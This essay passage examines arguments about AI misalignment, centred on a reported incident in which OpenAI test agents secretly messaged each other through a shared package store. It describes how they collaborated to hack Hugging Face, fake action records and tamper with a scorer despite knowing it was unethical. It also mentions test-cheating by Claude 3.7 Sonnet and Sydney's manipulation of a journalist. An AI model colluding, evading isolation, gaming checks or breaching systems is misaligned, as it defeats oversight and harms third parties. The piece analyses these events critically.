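METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined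 the attack.

METR found that the agents that hacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. Early reports had assumed that they wanted the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they had hacked Hugging Face because it held them. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They tried to fake the record, replace the software with an easier target and interfere with the scoring. They hoped that other test runs stored on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer checked their work. OpenAI had never set up a check of the record, so the flag alone would have been enough.

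#### A drive to score, or a way to finish?

On a normal task, an agent passes by doing what the task describes. The impossible tasks separated these two goals, much as researchers separated two goals in CoinRun by moving the coin. An agent that cared only about doing the task properly would report that it couldn't be done. Many of these agents were confident that their tasks were impossible but kept looking for a way to pass, which suggests a drive towards passing, or towards something very close to it.

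Other details make passing look more like a fallback. In the first hours on the message board, agents mostly worked together on valid solutions, and attempts to trick the scorer took over only later. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a drive for one's own score wouldn't explain, though the agents that recruited them often chose ones with little left to lose. METR reports that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

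Commentators mostly describe the agents as too determined to succeed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune that the system had followed its assigned goal throughout, but in an unexpected way. An expert quoted by Live Science compared the agents to a dog told to fetch a ball that runs through an open gate to find one in the park. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander calls the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI says the attack happened partly because the agents rarely "gave up", and adds that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

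But Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke before METR published its findings, and his description now seems too generous, because the dog in it does bring back a ball. The agents were assigned to exploit a particular weakness, and they spent days trying to make it look as though they had.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its evidence can't show whether the agents valued passing for its own sake. The answer would matter a great deal in a more powerful system. An agent that wants only to finish its current task has no use for the world's resources once the task is over, but one that wants passing scores in general could set itself easy tests forever, without needing anyone to use the results.

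The incident supports the first premise of the other-stimuli argument, that training leaves systems with drives aimed at something other than human welfare. It also counts against relying on a system's knowledge of ethics, since the agents recognised that the attack was wrong and still took part. But the agents pursued the most obvious proxy available, as someone who expects values to cluster would predict.

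The agents were not representative of current AI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model named in the report, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The 1,200 agents on the message board were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and most had impossible tasks. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

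### Friendly, or only weak?

Most people who use an AI system never see anything like this. Bentham's Bulldog takes their experience as evidence that training works, and calls existing models "nice and friendly". Collier similarly notes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, and that openly hostile behaviour was extremely rare.

Developers' own results also give some support to this view. In preference tests, Claude Opus 4 usually chose doing nothing over carrying out a harmful task. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes cheated at programming by writing code that just returned the answers needed to pass a test. After changes to monitoring and training, Anthropic found that this kind of cheating was 67 per cent lower on average in Opus 4. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low". However, the company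 is assessing its own product, and because risk depends on a model's abilities as well as its aims, a low rating could reflect either friendly aims or limited abilities.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms argues that no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage when they go wrong. He points to the flattering version of GPT-4o, to Grok, and to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that in 2023 declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage. He also argues that Claude's good behaviour partly depends on a written constitution, a set of principles that other AI models use to judge its answers, and that nobody knows whether those principles are correct.

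When the two men talked, Bentham's Bulldog conceded that the models were better described as not "agentic" than as nice, meaning that they didn't act on their own over many steps to reach a goal. This is a large concession, because a superintelligence would be agentic. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also agentic, and some worked for days.

But while weakness explains why failures do little harm, it does not explain why most conversations contain no failure at all. A weak system with no regard for its users could still insult them, give them careless advice or quietly spoil their work, yet models usually do none of these things. Training clearly controls behaviour well in the situations it covers, though it is still uncertain which drives produce the good behaviour.

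### Could the argument fail a test?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, think that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to refute. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count strange behaviour as evidence for the theory but dismiss friendly behaviour as something training would produce anyway. They want the theory to make predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and don't ask for evidence from a superintelligence itself.

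Barnett and colleagues compare this with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Without specific evidence, it is unreasonable to suspect the coworker of plotting to poison everyone, even if most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and rarely if ever catch an AI planning to kill everybody.

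Collier finds a related problem in the history of the argument. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to write AI by hand, and he predicted that its values would change unrecognisably as it improved itself. Modern AI is trained instead, and the book presents training as a reason to expect alien values. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because its conclusion stayed the same when the evidence changed completely.

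Replying to the Mechanize essay, S.K. argued that no known model could survive without people or take over the world. A model that tried to destroy humanity would therefore gain nothing, so we can learn little from the absence of attempts. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be reassuring, given what people have done to one another. A reader of the essay agreed that the dispute over alien preferences is a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as dangerous. Another argued that some risks follow logically from what a more capable system could do, so a lack of examples in weaker systems doesn't refute them.

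The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People know that poisoners are rare because they have long experience of colleagues, including many who could have poisoned somebody and didn't, but nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could get rid of their users without risk to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim that today's models are all secretly plotting, and an AI can have unintended drives without scheming.

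The complaint about one-sided evidence is stronger. A strange incident can reasonably teach us more than an ordinary day, but if an incident makes a theory more likely, its absence must make the theory at least slightly less likely. Suppose two theories start with equal probability. Under the theory of stray drives, a new kind of situation has a 30 per cent chance of revealing disturbing behaviour, and under the theory that training works, the chance is 10 per cent. If disturbing behaviour appears, the probability of stray drives rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 44 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why friendly behaviour in new situations should count as some evidence against stray drives. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer the charge better if they said how much it should count and which situations they had in mind.

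The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle this dispute, because both sides can say they expected it. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that strange, high-pressure conditions reveal what an AI is actually pursuing. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents, and gave flattery and reward hacking as examples. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Less than eight months after they wrote this, OpenAI's agents attempted it on a very large scale.

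#### Few options

Present systems are an especially poor test of the premise that the options that best satisfy an AI's drives do not include flourishing humans. A chatbot's options are the replies it could write. If it has a drive for approval, almost every reply that satisfies the drive has to please a real person, because nobody else is in the conversation to approve. A billion more friendly conversations would therefore be little evidence that chatbots care about people, because in none of them could a chatbot get approval without a person.

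The exceptions are cases in which a machine takes the person's place. Language models can favour prose that human readers dislike, and the agents might fool an automated scorer without completing their tasks. In both cases, something other than what people wanted could satisfy the standard. These cases make the premise more plausible but are far from establishing it. The agents could edit records and break into servers, but they could not build whatever they liked out of the matter around them, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have built.

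Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to gain power gradually, and they compare an intermediate system to Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but can't take over the world. If they are right, AIs' options will widen gradually too, and people will be able to see which AI drives turn away from humans while correction is still possible. In July, Hugging Face could still revoke the agents' access. When it did, one agent that had lost its connection concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.
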